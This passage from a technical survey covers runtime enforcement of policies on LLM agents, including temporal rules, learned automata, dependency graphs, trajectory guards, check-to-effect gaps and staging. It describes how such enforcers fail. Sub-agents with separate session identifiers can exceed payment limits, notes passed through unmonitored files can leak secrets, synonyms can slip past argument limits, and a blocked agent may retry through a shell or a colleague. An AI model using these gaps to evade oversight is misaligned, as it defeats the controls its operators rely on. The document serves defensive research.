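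Language models make the strict rule even harder to test because they choose tokens partly at random. Two runs with the same file can produce different emails, so a fair test would have to compare the probability of each email. An enforcer could rerun the assistant with a fake payroll file, but it would need many reruns to detect a small difference in those probabilities.

Enforcers therefore apply a stricter rule that they can check on one trace. R1 is the bluntest version, and it would block even the harmless orders of A and B. A more precise version tracks which data may have influenced each email. Neither version depends on recognising the secret in the text, so rewording the secret doesn't get around them.

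### Two sub-agents and one daily limit

Even a rule that an enforcer can check from one trace may fail if the work is spread over several. Suppose the office assistant starts two sub-agents to clear a backlog of invoices. Each is a language model in its own loop, with its own enforcer and record. Ana has sent two invoices for 400, and each sub-agent pays one on the same day.

| Record | Ana's total before the payment | Total if allowed | Decision |
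|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-agent's own record | 0 | 400 | allow |
| Second sub-agent's own record | 0 | 400 | allow |
| Shared record, at the second payment | 400 | 800 | block |

With separate records, each enforcer correctly applies the limit of 500 to the payments in its own record, and Ana receives 800. Ten sub-agents could pay her 5,000. R1 can fail in the same way if one sub-agent reads a confidential file and passes a summary to the other, which emails it to an outsider. The second sub-agent's record doesn't show that the file was read, so its enforcer allows the email.

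The remedy for R2 is a single total for all the sub-agents, but the enforcer must check and update that total in one step. If it checks both payments against a total of zero before it records either, it will approve both.

### Temporal rules checked before each call

Under a *temporal rule*, whether an action is allowed depends on what happened before it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers an enforcer for such rules. Its policy language Cedar evaluates each request alone, so the same request gets the same answer whatever happened earlier (InfoQ, 2026). A newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions about the past. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can require that an event happened within a set period or that a condition has held since an event, and it can count events or add up their values. In one AWS example, an agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it has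 looked up within the past hour.

Dogwood's unit of action is a request to a tool. The enforcer stores each earlier request in the session, along with who made it and its inputs and outputs. This is enough to enforce R1 and nearly enough to enforce R2. A time window can't be longer than 24 hours, so the company would probably limit payments over the past 24 hours instead of per calendar day. If the assistant paid Ana 300 at 11 p.m. and another 300 at 1 a.m., R2 would allow both payments, but the AWS version would block the second.

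The sub-agent problem applies here too. The history covers one session, and AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. The caller chooses the session's identifier, so two sub-agents with separate identifiers could send Ana 800 between them. Sub-agents can share a history if they use the same identifier, and the harness should set it so that the model can't change it. AWS passes the session's identity along a chain of its own components within one account and region, but any other software in the chain has to forward it.

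The enforcer can also lose its record of a confidential read when a new session starts. When the company changes its temporal rules, AWS ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. If the assistant continues the same conversation in a new session, its prompt still contains the confidential text.

Agent-C, from Kamath and colleagues, also checks tool calls, but its record includes facts from the tools' data, such as who owns an order. One of its rules requires an agent to identify the customer by email before fetching the details of an order. The identification call must have succeeded, the order must exist, and the customer must own it.

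In one test, a customer asked to return a camera to an agent running with DynaGuard, a guard model that judges an agent's output against written policies. The agent fetched the order and disclosed its details without first checking who the customer was. Across the open-weight models, agents with DynaGuard followed the rules 73.8% of the time, less often than with AgentSpec or Agent-C. Agent-C also raised the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

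Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL system records each call's tool, arguments, result and position in the run. Before a call executes, AgentLTL adds it to the record and checks whether any rule has definitely failed. Liveness rules, such as one that every search must eventually lead to a citation, have to wait for a review after the run.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial workflows of 2 to 50 tool calls. Without enforcement, the models were worst at keeping the calls in order, passing between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of its runs but passed only 15% of these checks, so checking only its answers would have missed most of its violations.

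When AgentLTL blocked violating calls and explained why, compliance scores rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 0.60 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This setting doesn't guarantee compliance, because a model can get a blocked call through by repeating it with the same arguments, although the models rarely did so.

Rules that use the agent's history can stop many attacks that a list of permitted tools can't. *Sapien* (2026) compares the two, assuming that an attacker controls the agent completely and can make any call the policy allows. The table gives the share of attacks blocked.

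| Benchmark | Only the tools the task needs | Sapien's rules |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The Toolathlon attacks misuse tools that the user's task also requires, so a list of allowed tools does little to stop them. Sapien's rules are also more detailed in other ways, so remembering earlier calls may not account for all of the improvement. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that still succeeded depended on the meaning of text. A rule about the sequence of calls can't distinguish the harmful versions from the harmless ones, because they differ only in the content of the text.

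### An automaton learned from normal runs

Whoever writes these temporal rules must anticipate each dangerous sequence. In *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, Dang (2026) instead derives an automaton from records of runs that people have verified as harmless. Its transitions are tool calls with limits on their arguments. The resulting *behavioural firewall* blocks any call that doesn't match a transition from the current state. It therefore blocks everything outside the patterns derived from those runs, unlike the automaton for R1, which blocks only one kind of sequence.

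The unit of action is again a tool call with its arguments, but the firewall has to store only its current state. Each check adds 2.2 milliseconds. In three structured workflows, 2.2% of attacks succeeded against the firewall, compared with 12.8% against a scanner that checked each call in isolation. Across all five scenarios, an average of 5.6% of attacks succeeded against the firewall. It caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail.

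Dang also used software to insert data theft into otherwise normal sequences of actions in 1,000 different ways. Only 14 of these attempts followed a permitted path, and the limits on arguments stopped all 14. However, attackers who replaced words with synonyms got past outdated limits 18% of the time. Dang concludes that sensitive arguments need a list of exact permitted values. A company can keep such a list for the accounts it pays, but not for the text of its emails.

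Normal work doesn't always follow one order. *TraceAegis* (2025) gives the example of a hospital agent that can contact either orthopaedics or psychiatry first when helping a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress. An automaton that had learned only one order would block the other. *TraceAegis* therefore looks for short groups of calls that keep the same order across runs.

Simplifying the automaton too much creates the opposite problem. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact machines based on which step directly follows which, and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. But knowing only the previous step isn't enough to enforce R1. Suppose that in some normal runs an internal email directly follows a confidential read, and in others an outside email directly follows an internal email. The trace `read_conf`, `send_in`, `send_out` then contains only pairs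 that occur in normal runs, but it breaks R1.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares both the order of calls and the source of each argument, which it records as the user, a trusted source or an untrusted one. It blocks calls that don't match known legitimate runs. Tracking sources works well for an account number, which usually has one clear source, but less well for a reworded summary, which may draw on everything the model has read.

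### A graph of dependencies in place of a log

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026, earlier titled *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*), Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues replace the list of past actions with a graph. Their enforcer, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and draws an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. FORGE checks only events with outside effects or security risks, such as sending an email, but it has to keep a record of every event that may have led to them.

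Two rules are enough to follow a secret through the graph:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), HasSecret(e').
```

The first line labels an event as secret if it contains sensitive data. The second passes the label to any event that depends on a labelled one. If the assistant reads a salary file, summarises it, rewords the summary and proposes an email, each step passes the label to the next, so the email is labelled too. Another rule can then block labelled emails to outsiders.

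The graph is most useful when several agents work at once. Suppose one sub-agent reads a confidential file while another handles outside email:

| What happens | One shared log | A separate log for each agent | Dependency graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second agent emails a caterer and has received nothing from the first | blocks a harmless email | allows it | allows it |
| The first agent sends the second a summary, and the second emails it to an outsider | blocks it | allows a leak | blocks it |

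A shared log shows that the read came before the email, but not whether it influenced the email. Separate logs leave out the message between the agents. The graph includes that message and gives the right answer in both cases.

For a single agent, the graph may be no more precise than R1. Nobody can tell which parts of the prompt shaped a model's reply, so FORGE assumes that each reply depends on every message in the model's history. Once the assistant has read a salary file, all its later emails carry the label, including one to the caterer.

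The graph doesn't solve the problem of the two payments either, because the sub-agents work in parallel and neither transfer depends on the other. If the enforcer checked each transfer against only the events that led to it, it would allow both. Enforcing R2 requires a shared total, however carefully the enforcer tracks influence.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system of five agents that look up drug information in a US government database. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could use the data. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none, and the system still answered all 15 questions correctly.

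A larger test on AgentDojo compared two FORGE policies. The *information-flow policy* blocks any consequential call once untrusted content enters the agent's context. The *provenance policy* checks the call itself, including whether the user requested its effect and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. In every setup in the table, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

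| Enforcement | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| List of tools selected for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but agents completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the provenance policy. Much of the drop in task completion under strict information-flow control therefore comes from treating everything in the context as a possible influence on every call. The provenance policy still reduced task completion by 21 percentage points compared with no enforcement.

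Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE enforces its policy if every relevant action passes through it and the graph contains every relevant dependency. Unnecessary dependencies can only make FORGE block too much, but a secret can leak if the graph is missing one, as it would be if two sub-agents exchanged notes through a file that FORGE doesn't monitor.

### Guards that judge the whole run

A dependency graph shows what may have influenced an email, but not whether the email is harmful. A *trajectory guard* is a judge that reads the run and decides whether its actions are dangerous in combination. It judges the whole run as one unit, so it must keep a record of the user's request and every call and result.

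Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, trained three guard models on complete runs of an agent that operates a computer, then tested the models on runs from the AgentHazard benchmark. When GPT-5.5 powered the agent, seven existing guard models judged 38.8% of runs correctly on average, compared with 82.4% for the newly trained ones. The average share of unsafe runs caught rose from 20% to 91%.

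The trained guards also raised frequent false alarms. The published scores imply that the test contained 195 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones, and that the guards flagged between 26 and 32 of the safe runs. A guard that flagged every run would have been correct 74% of the time. The overall accuracy therefore makes the trained guards look better than they would be in ordinary work, where most runs are safe.

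These guards judged only finished runs, when it was too late to prevent harm. *ATBench* (2026), another benchmark for trajectory guards, also can't show whether a guard would have intervened in time, because it labels whole runs and not individual steps. A guard that judges an unfinished run may have to guess what the agent will do next, and it may stop harmless work if it guesses wrong.

In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this timing problem on 1,139 simulated runs. For each run, they marked the first sign of danger and the step at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one example, the first sign is a warning that certain files are critical, and the harmful step is the agent's command to delete them without confirmation. Sixteen models read the runs one step at a time and could interrupt at any point. An interruption counted as good if it came after the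 first sign and before the harmful step.

On average, the models interrupted 46.6% of runs before the first sign of danger and only 0.4% too late. GPT-4o had the highest rate of well-timed interruptions, at 40.7%, but an interruption counted only if it also named the exact type of risk. All the runs end in harm, so the test can't measure how often a model would stop a safe run. But a model that interrupts before there is any sign of danger would probably stop many safe runs too. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have better timing.

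Some early interruptions were reactions to single words. Sun and colleagues replaced terms such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones and repeated the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro then interrupted at the right time in 115 cases where it had previously interrupted too early, compared with 27 for the open-weight model QwQ-32B. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemini is better at following a developing risk, but it also suggests that alarming words had triggered those 115 early interruptions.

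An enforcer can let a run continue past the first sign of danger and refuse a dangerous command, such as a deletion, when the agent proposes it. *StepGuard* does this with a trained judge that assesses one call at a time, based on the user's request, the tool descriptions, the history of the run and the proposed call. The training data includes pairs of runs that are identical up to a risky step, where one run takes the dangerous action and the other declines it or finds a safe alternative. This teaches the judge to assess the proposed action instead of reacting to a suspicious history.

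On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. These results suggest that an enforcer can use the whole history without stopping many harmless runs, as long as it waits for a specific action to judge. Waiting works only if blocking the last step is enough to prevent the harm. If the two sub-agents have already paid Ana 800, refusing the next transfer doesn't recover the extra 300.

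Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, look for gradual danger in the agent's hidden states. Their monitor, DART, treats each new piece of context as one step, such as a user's message or a tool result together with what the agent wrote just before it. It measures how far each step moves the hidden state in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour, and adds up the movements:

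$$A_t=\sum_{i\le t}(h_{i+1}-h_i)\cdot u=(h_{t+1}-h_0)\cdot u$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state before step $i$, $h_0$ is the state before the run begins, and $u$ is the unsafe direction. The intermediate states cancel, so the total depends only on the first and latest states. If the total passes a threshold, DART adds a warning to the prompt before the agent's next action. DART also keeps each step's score so that it can find the step that contributed most when it writes the warning.

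Harmless steps may also each move the hidden state slightly in the unsafe direction, and over a long run these movements can add up and hide an attack. DART therefore adjusts $u$ to ignore changes typical of ordinary work. On a benchmark that hides attacks inside normal tasks, this adjustment raised the detection rate from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

On another benchmark, where every message in a conversation advances the attack, DART detected all the attacks, with an average false-alarm rate of 12%. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 84% to 25%. Some still succeeded because DART only warns the agent, which can go ahead anyway.

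## Effects that come after the check

Even with a complete record of the run so far, an enforcer decides whether to allow an action before the action takes effect. Classical enforcement assumes that an allowed action takes effect immediately and exactly as checked. But an agent's action may wait in a queue overnight or change more than its arguments describe, so a decision that was correct at the time of the check may be wrong for the effects that follow.

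### Four gaps between check and effect

| Gap | What the enforcer approves | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes before the action runs | an email to a mailing list whose members are all colleagues | an administrator adds an outside auditor to the list just before the email goes out |
| The action starts something that runs later | an email scheduled for 9 a.m. tomorrow | the user withdraws permission this evening, and the mail server still sends the email |
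| The action leaves a record that shapes later behaviour | a note with salary totals in the assistant's memory | next week, a new session with an empty trace reads the note and emails the totals to an outsider |
| The action does more than the enforcer approved | a transfer of 200 to Ana | the payment software also emails Ana a receipt, although the assistant has read a confidential file |

The enforcer could still stop the email to the mailing list if it received the information about the auditor before the harness ran the call. When the user withdraws permission for the scheduled email, the enforcer can't stop it by refusing a call, because the harness has already run the scheduling call and the mail server will send the message without a new proposal.

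Whether the scheduled email breaks a rule can also depend on which event counts as the action. Suppose a rule forbids emailing after the user withdraws permission. The run complies if the trace records tool calls, because the scheduling call comes before the withdrawal, but it breaks the rule if the trace records effects, because the email is sent after the withdrawal. An automaton for this rule works correctly on both traces, but only the trace of effects matches what the user meant.

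### How a shield allows for a known delay

Researchers studied delay in physical systems before they studied it in agents. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields for a car whose information about its surroundings is out of date. The paper divides time into steps and assumes that the information is at most $\delta$ steps old.

At each step, the shield has the last known state $s$ and a queue of the $\delta$ actions that the car has chosen since then. It doesn't know the current state, but it can work out every state that is still possible. These states form the *forward set*:

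$$S_F=\{s' : \text{the actions } a_1,\dots,a_\delta \text{ can lead from } s \text{ to } s'\}$$

One action sequence can lead to many states because people and other cars also move. The shield allows a new action only if the car could stay safe afterwards from every one of those states, while still relying on old information.

In one model, a step lasts half a second and a pedestrian can move 1 metre per step. The car must not drive faster than 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian ahead. Suppose the information is three steps old and the car is now 7 metres from the pedestrian's last known position. The pedestrian may have walked 3 metres towards the car and be only 4 metres away, so the shield must already have slowed the car to 2 m/s or less.

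The software computes the shield by solving the safety game with no delay, then with a delay of one step, two steps and so on. If the car can't stay safe from some state with a short delay, it can't do so with a longer one either, so the software can discard that state before solving the next game. This saves a lot of computation, but the amount needed in the worst case still grows exponentially with the delay. In the pedestrian model, the computation took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

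When the shield replaces an unsafe action, it picks the safe action with the best average result over the forward set. One way to measure a result is by the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state.

The shields prevented every collision in a driving simulator, and they made the car brake earlier when the delay was longer. In another test, a robot collected treasure on a grid while avoiding a child. As the delay increased from zero to three steps, the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps, and the robot's average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8. The shield can therefore remain sound despite the delay, but it has to restrict the robot more.

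### Releasing an action early when compliance is certain

An enforcer can also delay actions itself. An edit automaton, for example, may hold back an action until later actions make the run compliant. *Predictive Runtime Enforcement* (Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues, 2016) shortens this delay by using advance knowledge of the program.

Their example is a program that writes letters to a file, which must end in `!` or `?`. An enforcer that knows nothing about the program has to hold every letter until one of those marks arrives. If it knows that the program always writes three letters and then `!`, it can save each letter immediately. Let $\varphi$ be the set of compliant traces, $\psi$ the set of traces the program can produce, and $\sigma$ the trace so far. The enforcer releases all of $\sigma$ if

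$$\text{for every } c \text{ with } \sigma c\in\psi,\ \text{some beginning } c' \text{ of } c \text{ gives } \sigma c'\in\varphi$$

That is, every possible continuation must make the trace compliant at some point. Under Ray's pay-then-confirm rule, such an enforcer could allow a payment at once if it could determine that a confirmation would always follow.

Pinisetty and colleagues point out that prediction doesn't help enforce safety properties such as R1, R2 and R3, because the enforcer never has to hold an action while it waits for later ones.

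### Why an agent's delay rarely has a known limit

A delayed shield must be given the longest possible delay. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) points out that nobody can compute an agent's worst-case running time. The number of model calls depends on the model's own reasoning, and an agent that keeps revising its plan may never finish. A scheduled email can add days to the delay, and a saved note can add months.

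The shield also needs a limit on how much can change in each step. A pedestrian's walking speed is limited, but a user can withdraw permission in a single step, and a price can jump from $500 to $700. For a scheduled email, the forward set always includes a world in which the user has withdrawn permission, so a worst-case shield would forbid every scheduled email.

Predictive enforcement requires a reliable description of what the program will do next. A company may have one for the fixed code around a model, but not for the model's own choices. Agent researchers have therefore mostly tried to shorten the time between the check and the effect, check again before the effect, or hold the effect back.

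### When the world changes before the action runs

Security engineers call this problem *time of check to time of use*, or TOCTOU. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap: Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Vulnerabilities in LLM-Enabled Agents*, looked for it between an agent's tool calls. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, consists of 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two calls. They labelled a task vulnerable if an early call reads something and a later call relies on it staying the same. Of the 66 tasks, 56 met this criterion.

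They tried three countermeasures on an agent powered by GPT-4o:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | a model rewords the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans | tasks with vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | an automaton looks for pairs of calls that GPT-4o has labelled as risky | it detected 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent produced |
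| Fusing tools | software runs both calls as one operation | the average time between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to about five in a set of 66 tasks. The 12% looks too low, given that 55 of the 66 tasks had vulnerable plans. It probably counts only the runs that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. The shorter time between calls is therefore the more convincing result.

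Fusing two calls also makes them count as one action, so the enforcer has to check the pair as a single proposal. The model can't read the result of the first call before the second one runs, so fusing doesn't suit tasks where the model has to make a judgement in between.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem within a single step of a browser agent. The agent captures the page, the model plans for several seconds, and the agent acts on a page that may have changed. In one test, the user wants a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent captures it and $700 when the agent clicks "buy".

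In a test of ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, all ten failed whenever a price, a stock level or the validity of a login code changed during planning. Seven also clicked the wrong item when the page layout changed. The other three avoided this error because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen.

Their remedy records changes to the page while the model plans, then checks that record just before the agent acts. If it finds a relevant change, it cancels the action and alerts the user. On the one agent they equipped with it, the failure rate fell from 100% to 0% across all 14 cases. A prompt that warned the agent about page changes made no difference. However, a harmless change, such as a new advertisement, can also cause the remedy to cancel an action.

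A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains because the check and the click are still separate operations. The system that carries out the action can remove the gap by performing the check itself. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. The company's mail server could similarly check the members of a mailing list as it sends the email.

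### When an approved action starts something that runs later

A check just before the scheduling call can't stop the scheduled email, because the user withdraws permission hours later. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that many systems check an authorisation once and then trust it indefinitely. One of the surveyed papers proposes giving an agent permissions that expire when a subtask ends. An expired permission would prevent the agent from proposing new actions, but it would stop the 9 a.m. email only if the mail server checked the permission again before sending.

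To check again, the enforcer also has to connect the later event to the agent. This is difficult when the agent hands a job to the operating system's scheduler, because the job doesn't descend from the agent's process. AgentSight can miss such a job.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring tool that attaches a label to each interaction with the model. As in ActPlane, the kernel passes the label on to the processes the agent starts and to the files they write. An unrelated process that later opens one of those files also receives the label. A new user request starts a new label linked to the old one, so the tool doesn't merge all later work into a single chain.

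In two case studies, AgentLoupe traced later events back to the model interactions that caused them. One involved a delayed job, and the other a file that one session wrote and another read. The tool added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time of three coding tasks. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it misses a link or adds a false one, and two cases are too few to estimate this.

AgentLoupe only observes, so it wouldn't have stopped either event. An enforcer could use such labels to find the permission behind a job and check whether it still applies. This would work for a job on the company's own computer, but the labels wouldn't stay attached to an email sent to an outside provider's server.

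### When a note outlives the session

The note with salary totals defeats R1 because the automaton starts the new session in the state "no file read". To prevent this, the enforcer could store a "confidential" label with the note and restore the "file read" state whenever the assistant opens it.

Notes can also contain instructions. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested whether models saved an instruction planted in a document and whether they acted on it in a later session. Some models that saved the instruction seemed safe because they never acted on it during a task that gave them little reason to use the relevant tool. When a different task called for that tool, they sometimes followed the instruction.

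An enforcer therefore needs to check both the notes an agent saves and any later actions based on them. Checking the user's messages isn't enough, because in these tests the instruction came from a document the agent retrieved.

### When an action does more than the enforcer approved

Ana's receipt came from the payment software, so nothing in the `transfer` call would have revealed it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an enforcer for this problem called EffectMatch, which compares the lasting changes an action makes with the changes the application approved.

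In their main example, an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database has a *trigger*, a rule that automatically makes a second change, and this one adds a notification. EffectMatch handles the update in four steps:

1. The application lists the changes it approves, here one change to one invoice.
2. EffectMatch runs the update inside a database transaction, which keeps all changes provisional.
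3. It collects every provisional change, including the notification that the trigger added.
4. It makes the changes permanent only if they match the approved list. Here they don't match, so it cancels both.

If $A$ is the approved set of changes and $E$ is the observed set, the result is one of three verdicts:

- *Exact*: $E$ is complete and equals $A$.
- *Diverged*: $E$ is complete but differs from $A$.
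- *Indeterminate*: EffectMatch can't establish that $E$ is complete.

Work that depends on a result can continue only if the result is exact. Each approval applies to one execution in one state of the data. If the company blocks the supplier after approving the payment, the approval is no longer valid, so EffectMatch also covers some cases where circumstances change between approval and execution.

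The largest test ran each of 206 shopping, customer support and travel tasks three times. The researchers also repeated the runs with one change left out or made twice. They compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with a simple safeguard that discards the result if any tool reports an error.

| Outcome, out of 618 runs | Direct execution | Discard after a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
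| Correct results saved | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved after a missing change | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved after a repeated change | 138 | 138 | 0 |

EffectMatch made no errors in this test, but its list of approved changes came from earlier correct runs. The test therefore shows that the comparison works, but not that a company could write the list in advance. A smaller test provides better evidence that it could. The researchers wrote the approvals for 12 business tasks using the requests, the starting data and the business rules. EffectMatch then saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones.

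A test on three database tasks shows why checking the call alone isn't enough. Triggers altered the result of the database command while the command itself stayed the same. An AgentSpec rule that checked the command approved all 27 wrong results, and EffectMatch rejected them all. The AgentSpec rule did catch unapproved changes when they appeared in the command.

A more capable judge wouldn't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, where one case in each pair had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed eight of the harmless cases and therefore their eight harmful counterparts. It withheld both cases in the other 30 pairs. Checking the changes after execution, but before saving them, separated all 38 pairs correctly.

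### Holding effects until an inspection

EffectMatch's provisional changes are an example of *staging*, in which an enforcer holds effects back, inspects them, and then commits or discards them. Staging can cover a whole task as well as a single action. Suppose Ana has sent two invoices for 300 each, and the user asks the assistant to pay both today and tell her, but R2 allows only 500.

| What the assistant does | With a check on each call | With staging |
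|---|---|---|
| pays the first 300 | Ana receives 300 | the transfer waits |
| emails Ana that both payments are on their way | Ana receives the email | the email waits |
| tries to pay the second 300 | the enforcer blocks it | the transfer waits |
| finishes | Ana has 300 and a false message | the total is 600, so the enforcer discards everything |

Both methods enforce R2, but only staging prevents the half-finished result. With staging, the enforcer in effect treats the whole task as one action. *Cordon* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind that keeps changes to local data reversible and holds outside effects. Before releasing anything, it checks the staged effects together with the agent's permissions and the record of which data influenced which action. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly commits a task only if the result meets the task's conditions and breaks none of its fixed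 rules. Otherwise, it rolls back or compensates for what the agent has done.

Staging lengthens the time between the proposal and the effect. More can change in that time, so the final check has to use current information. EffectMatch locks the relevant database tables so that other programs can't alter them before it commits or cancels its changes. The company can't lock a user's permission in this way, but it can check the permission at the last moment. It could keep the scheduled email in its own outbox until 9 a.m., then check the permission and the recipients before sending it.

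### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

Steinder and Franke propose that the software running an agent should classify every tool call by whether its effects can be undone. They would require stronger authorisation for irreversible calls.

| Kind of effect | Office example | What can the company do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | an edit to an internal file with a saved earlier version | restore the earlier version |
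| Compensable | a hotel booking with a cancellation fee | cancel it and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | an email that an outsider has read | send a correction, but the outsider still knows the contents |

*Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, books a hotel and sends a confirmation email before the flight reservation fails. The agent can cancel the hotel, but it can't take back the email. Atomix therefore separates running a tool from making its effects final, and it holds irreversible effects until the rest of the work is ready.

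An effect can change from reversible to irreversible. The company can delete an email while it is in the outbox, but can't undo the effect once somebody outside has read it. The enforcer therefore has to classify the effect at a particular time, and can't do so from the tool's name alone.

The saga is a standard method in database research for handling compensable effects, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Each step of a long task has a second action that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. For example, if the software booked a room, paid a caterer and then failed at the next step, it would request a refund from the caterer, then cancel the room.

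Sagas work best when engineers know the steps in advance and can write a compensating action for each. Steinder and Franke point out that an agent chooses its steps as it goes. SagaLLM, one of the systems that *POLAR* reviews, has a language model generate the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow. Those actions may be wrong, and each is a new proposal that the enforcer needs to check.

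### Effects that staging can't hold back

Staging must happen before an outsider reads a message. If the enforcer releases an email that breaks R1 or R3, no later step can make the information secret again.

Like an edit automaton, staging fails when the agent needs an action's real result before it can continue. If the assistant has to ask Ana for her account number before it can pay her, the company could split the task into two parts and check each separately, but the second check couldn't undo the email already sent to Ana. A search on an outside website has the same problem, because the site must receive the search terms before it can return anything.

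Some outside services offer no provisional mode. EffectMatch can limit what it sends to such a service and read the result afterwards. If the result is wrong or unclear, EffectMatch can stop dependent work, but it can't reverse the change. In a test on GitHub, it detected all 40 cases where an issue's title didn't match the expected one, but left the incorrect titles in place.

A lost reply causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant asks the bank to pay Ana 200 and the connection fails before the bank confirms the payment. The assistant can't tell whether the bank has moved the money. If it tries again, Ana may receive 400, and if it doesn't, she may receive nothing. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) argues that better reasoning can't guarantee the right choice when both situations look the same to the model.

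The bank can remove the danger by making the payment *idempotent*, meaning that repeating the request has no further effect. The assistant attaches a unique number to the payment, and the bank ignores a second request with the same number. A *guarded write* protects against out-of-date information by changing a record only if its version hasn't changed since the agent read it.

Wang tested tools with and without such features, using agents built on three families of models. The features reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50.0 points. They depend on the outside service, so the company can't add them by improving its own enforcer. They make it safe to repeat a correctly approved payment but don't recover one that the enforcer should have blocked.

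## What blocking an action does to the agent and its task

When an enforcer blocks a payment, the agent's session continues. Classical enforcement assumes that intervening is harmless and doesn't change what the program attempts next. The second assumption usually fails for a language model agent, because the harness adds the refusal to the prompt the model uses to generate its next proposal.

Suppose the office assistant has read a confidential file, and R1 blocks its email to an accountant at another firm. The assistant might tell the user that it can't send the email. It might also propose the same email again, try to send it through `run_shell`, or ask a colleague to forward it.

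### A block as an input to the agent

Because a blocked proposal leaves no entry in Ray's trace, the theory can prove that no forbidden effect occurs. Ray notes that the theory doesn't cover the delay a block causes, whether the agent can see the block, what the block changes in the agent's memory, or any retries.

A two-step example shows why these omissions matter. Assistants A and B each make two proposals. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so its scores don't distinguish violations from harmless actions. Each assistant's first proposal is a violation with probability $q$. A's second proposal is always harmless. B's second proposal is harmless if the enforcer allowed its first, but is a violation with probability $p$ if the enforcer blocked it.

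Without an enforcer, A and B produce identical records, and the judge is equally accurate on both. Now suppose the company will accept no violations at all. It has to block the first proposal from either assistant. It can then allow A's second proposal, but it has to block B's. The expected number of harmless proposals it blocks is

$$\text{A: } 1-q\qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-q)+(1-p)$$

With $q=0.1$ and $p=0.5$, this gives 0.9 for A and 1.4 for B. The difference appears only after an action is blocked, so we could not detect it from any number of unguarded runs and judge scores. Many of the judge tests described earlier used this kind of data.

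Ray also works through a model with retries. The first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and it is a violation in 80% of high-scoring cases and 20% of low-scoring ones. Allowing a proposal ends the run. Blocking the first proposal leads to one more, which always gets the same low score. That second proposal is a violation 60% of the time after a blocked high score, but only 2% of the time after a blocked low score.

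In an example with invented probabilities, an enforcer that blocks only high-scoring proposals lets a violation through in 36% of runs. Low-scoring first proposals account for 12 of those percentage points, and retries after a block account for the other 24. To keep violations to 5% of runs, an enforcer with a full record of past proposals, including refused ones, blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for one that uses only the current score and step number. Enforcers should therefore record refused proposals even though those proposals had no effect.

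### Reruns with the enforcer switched on

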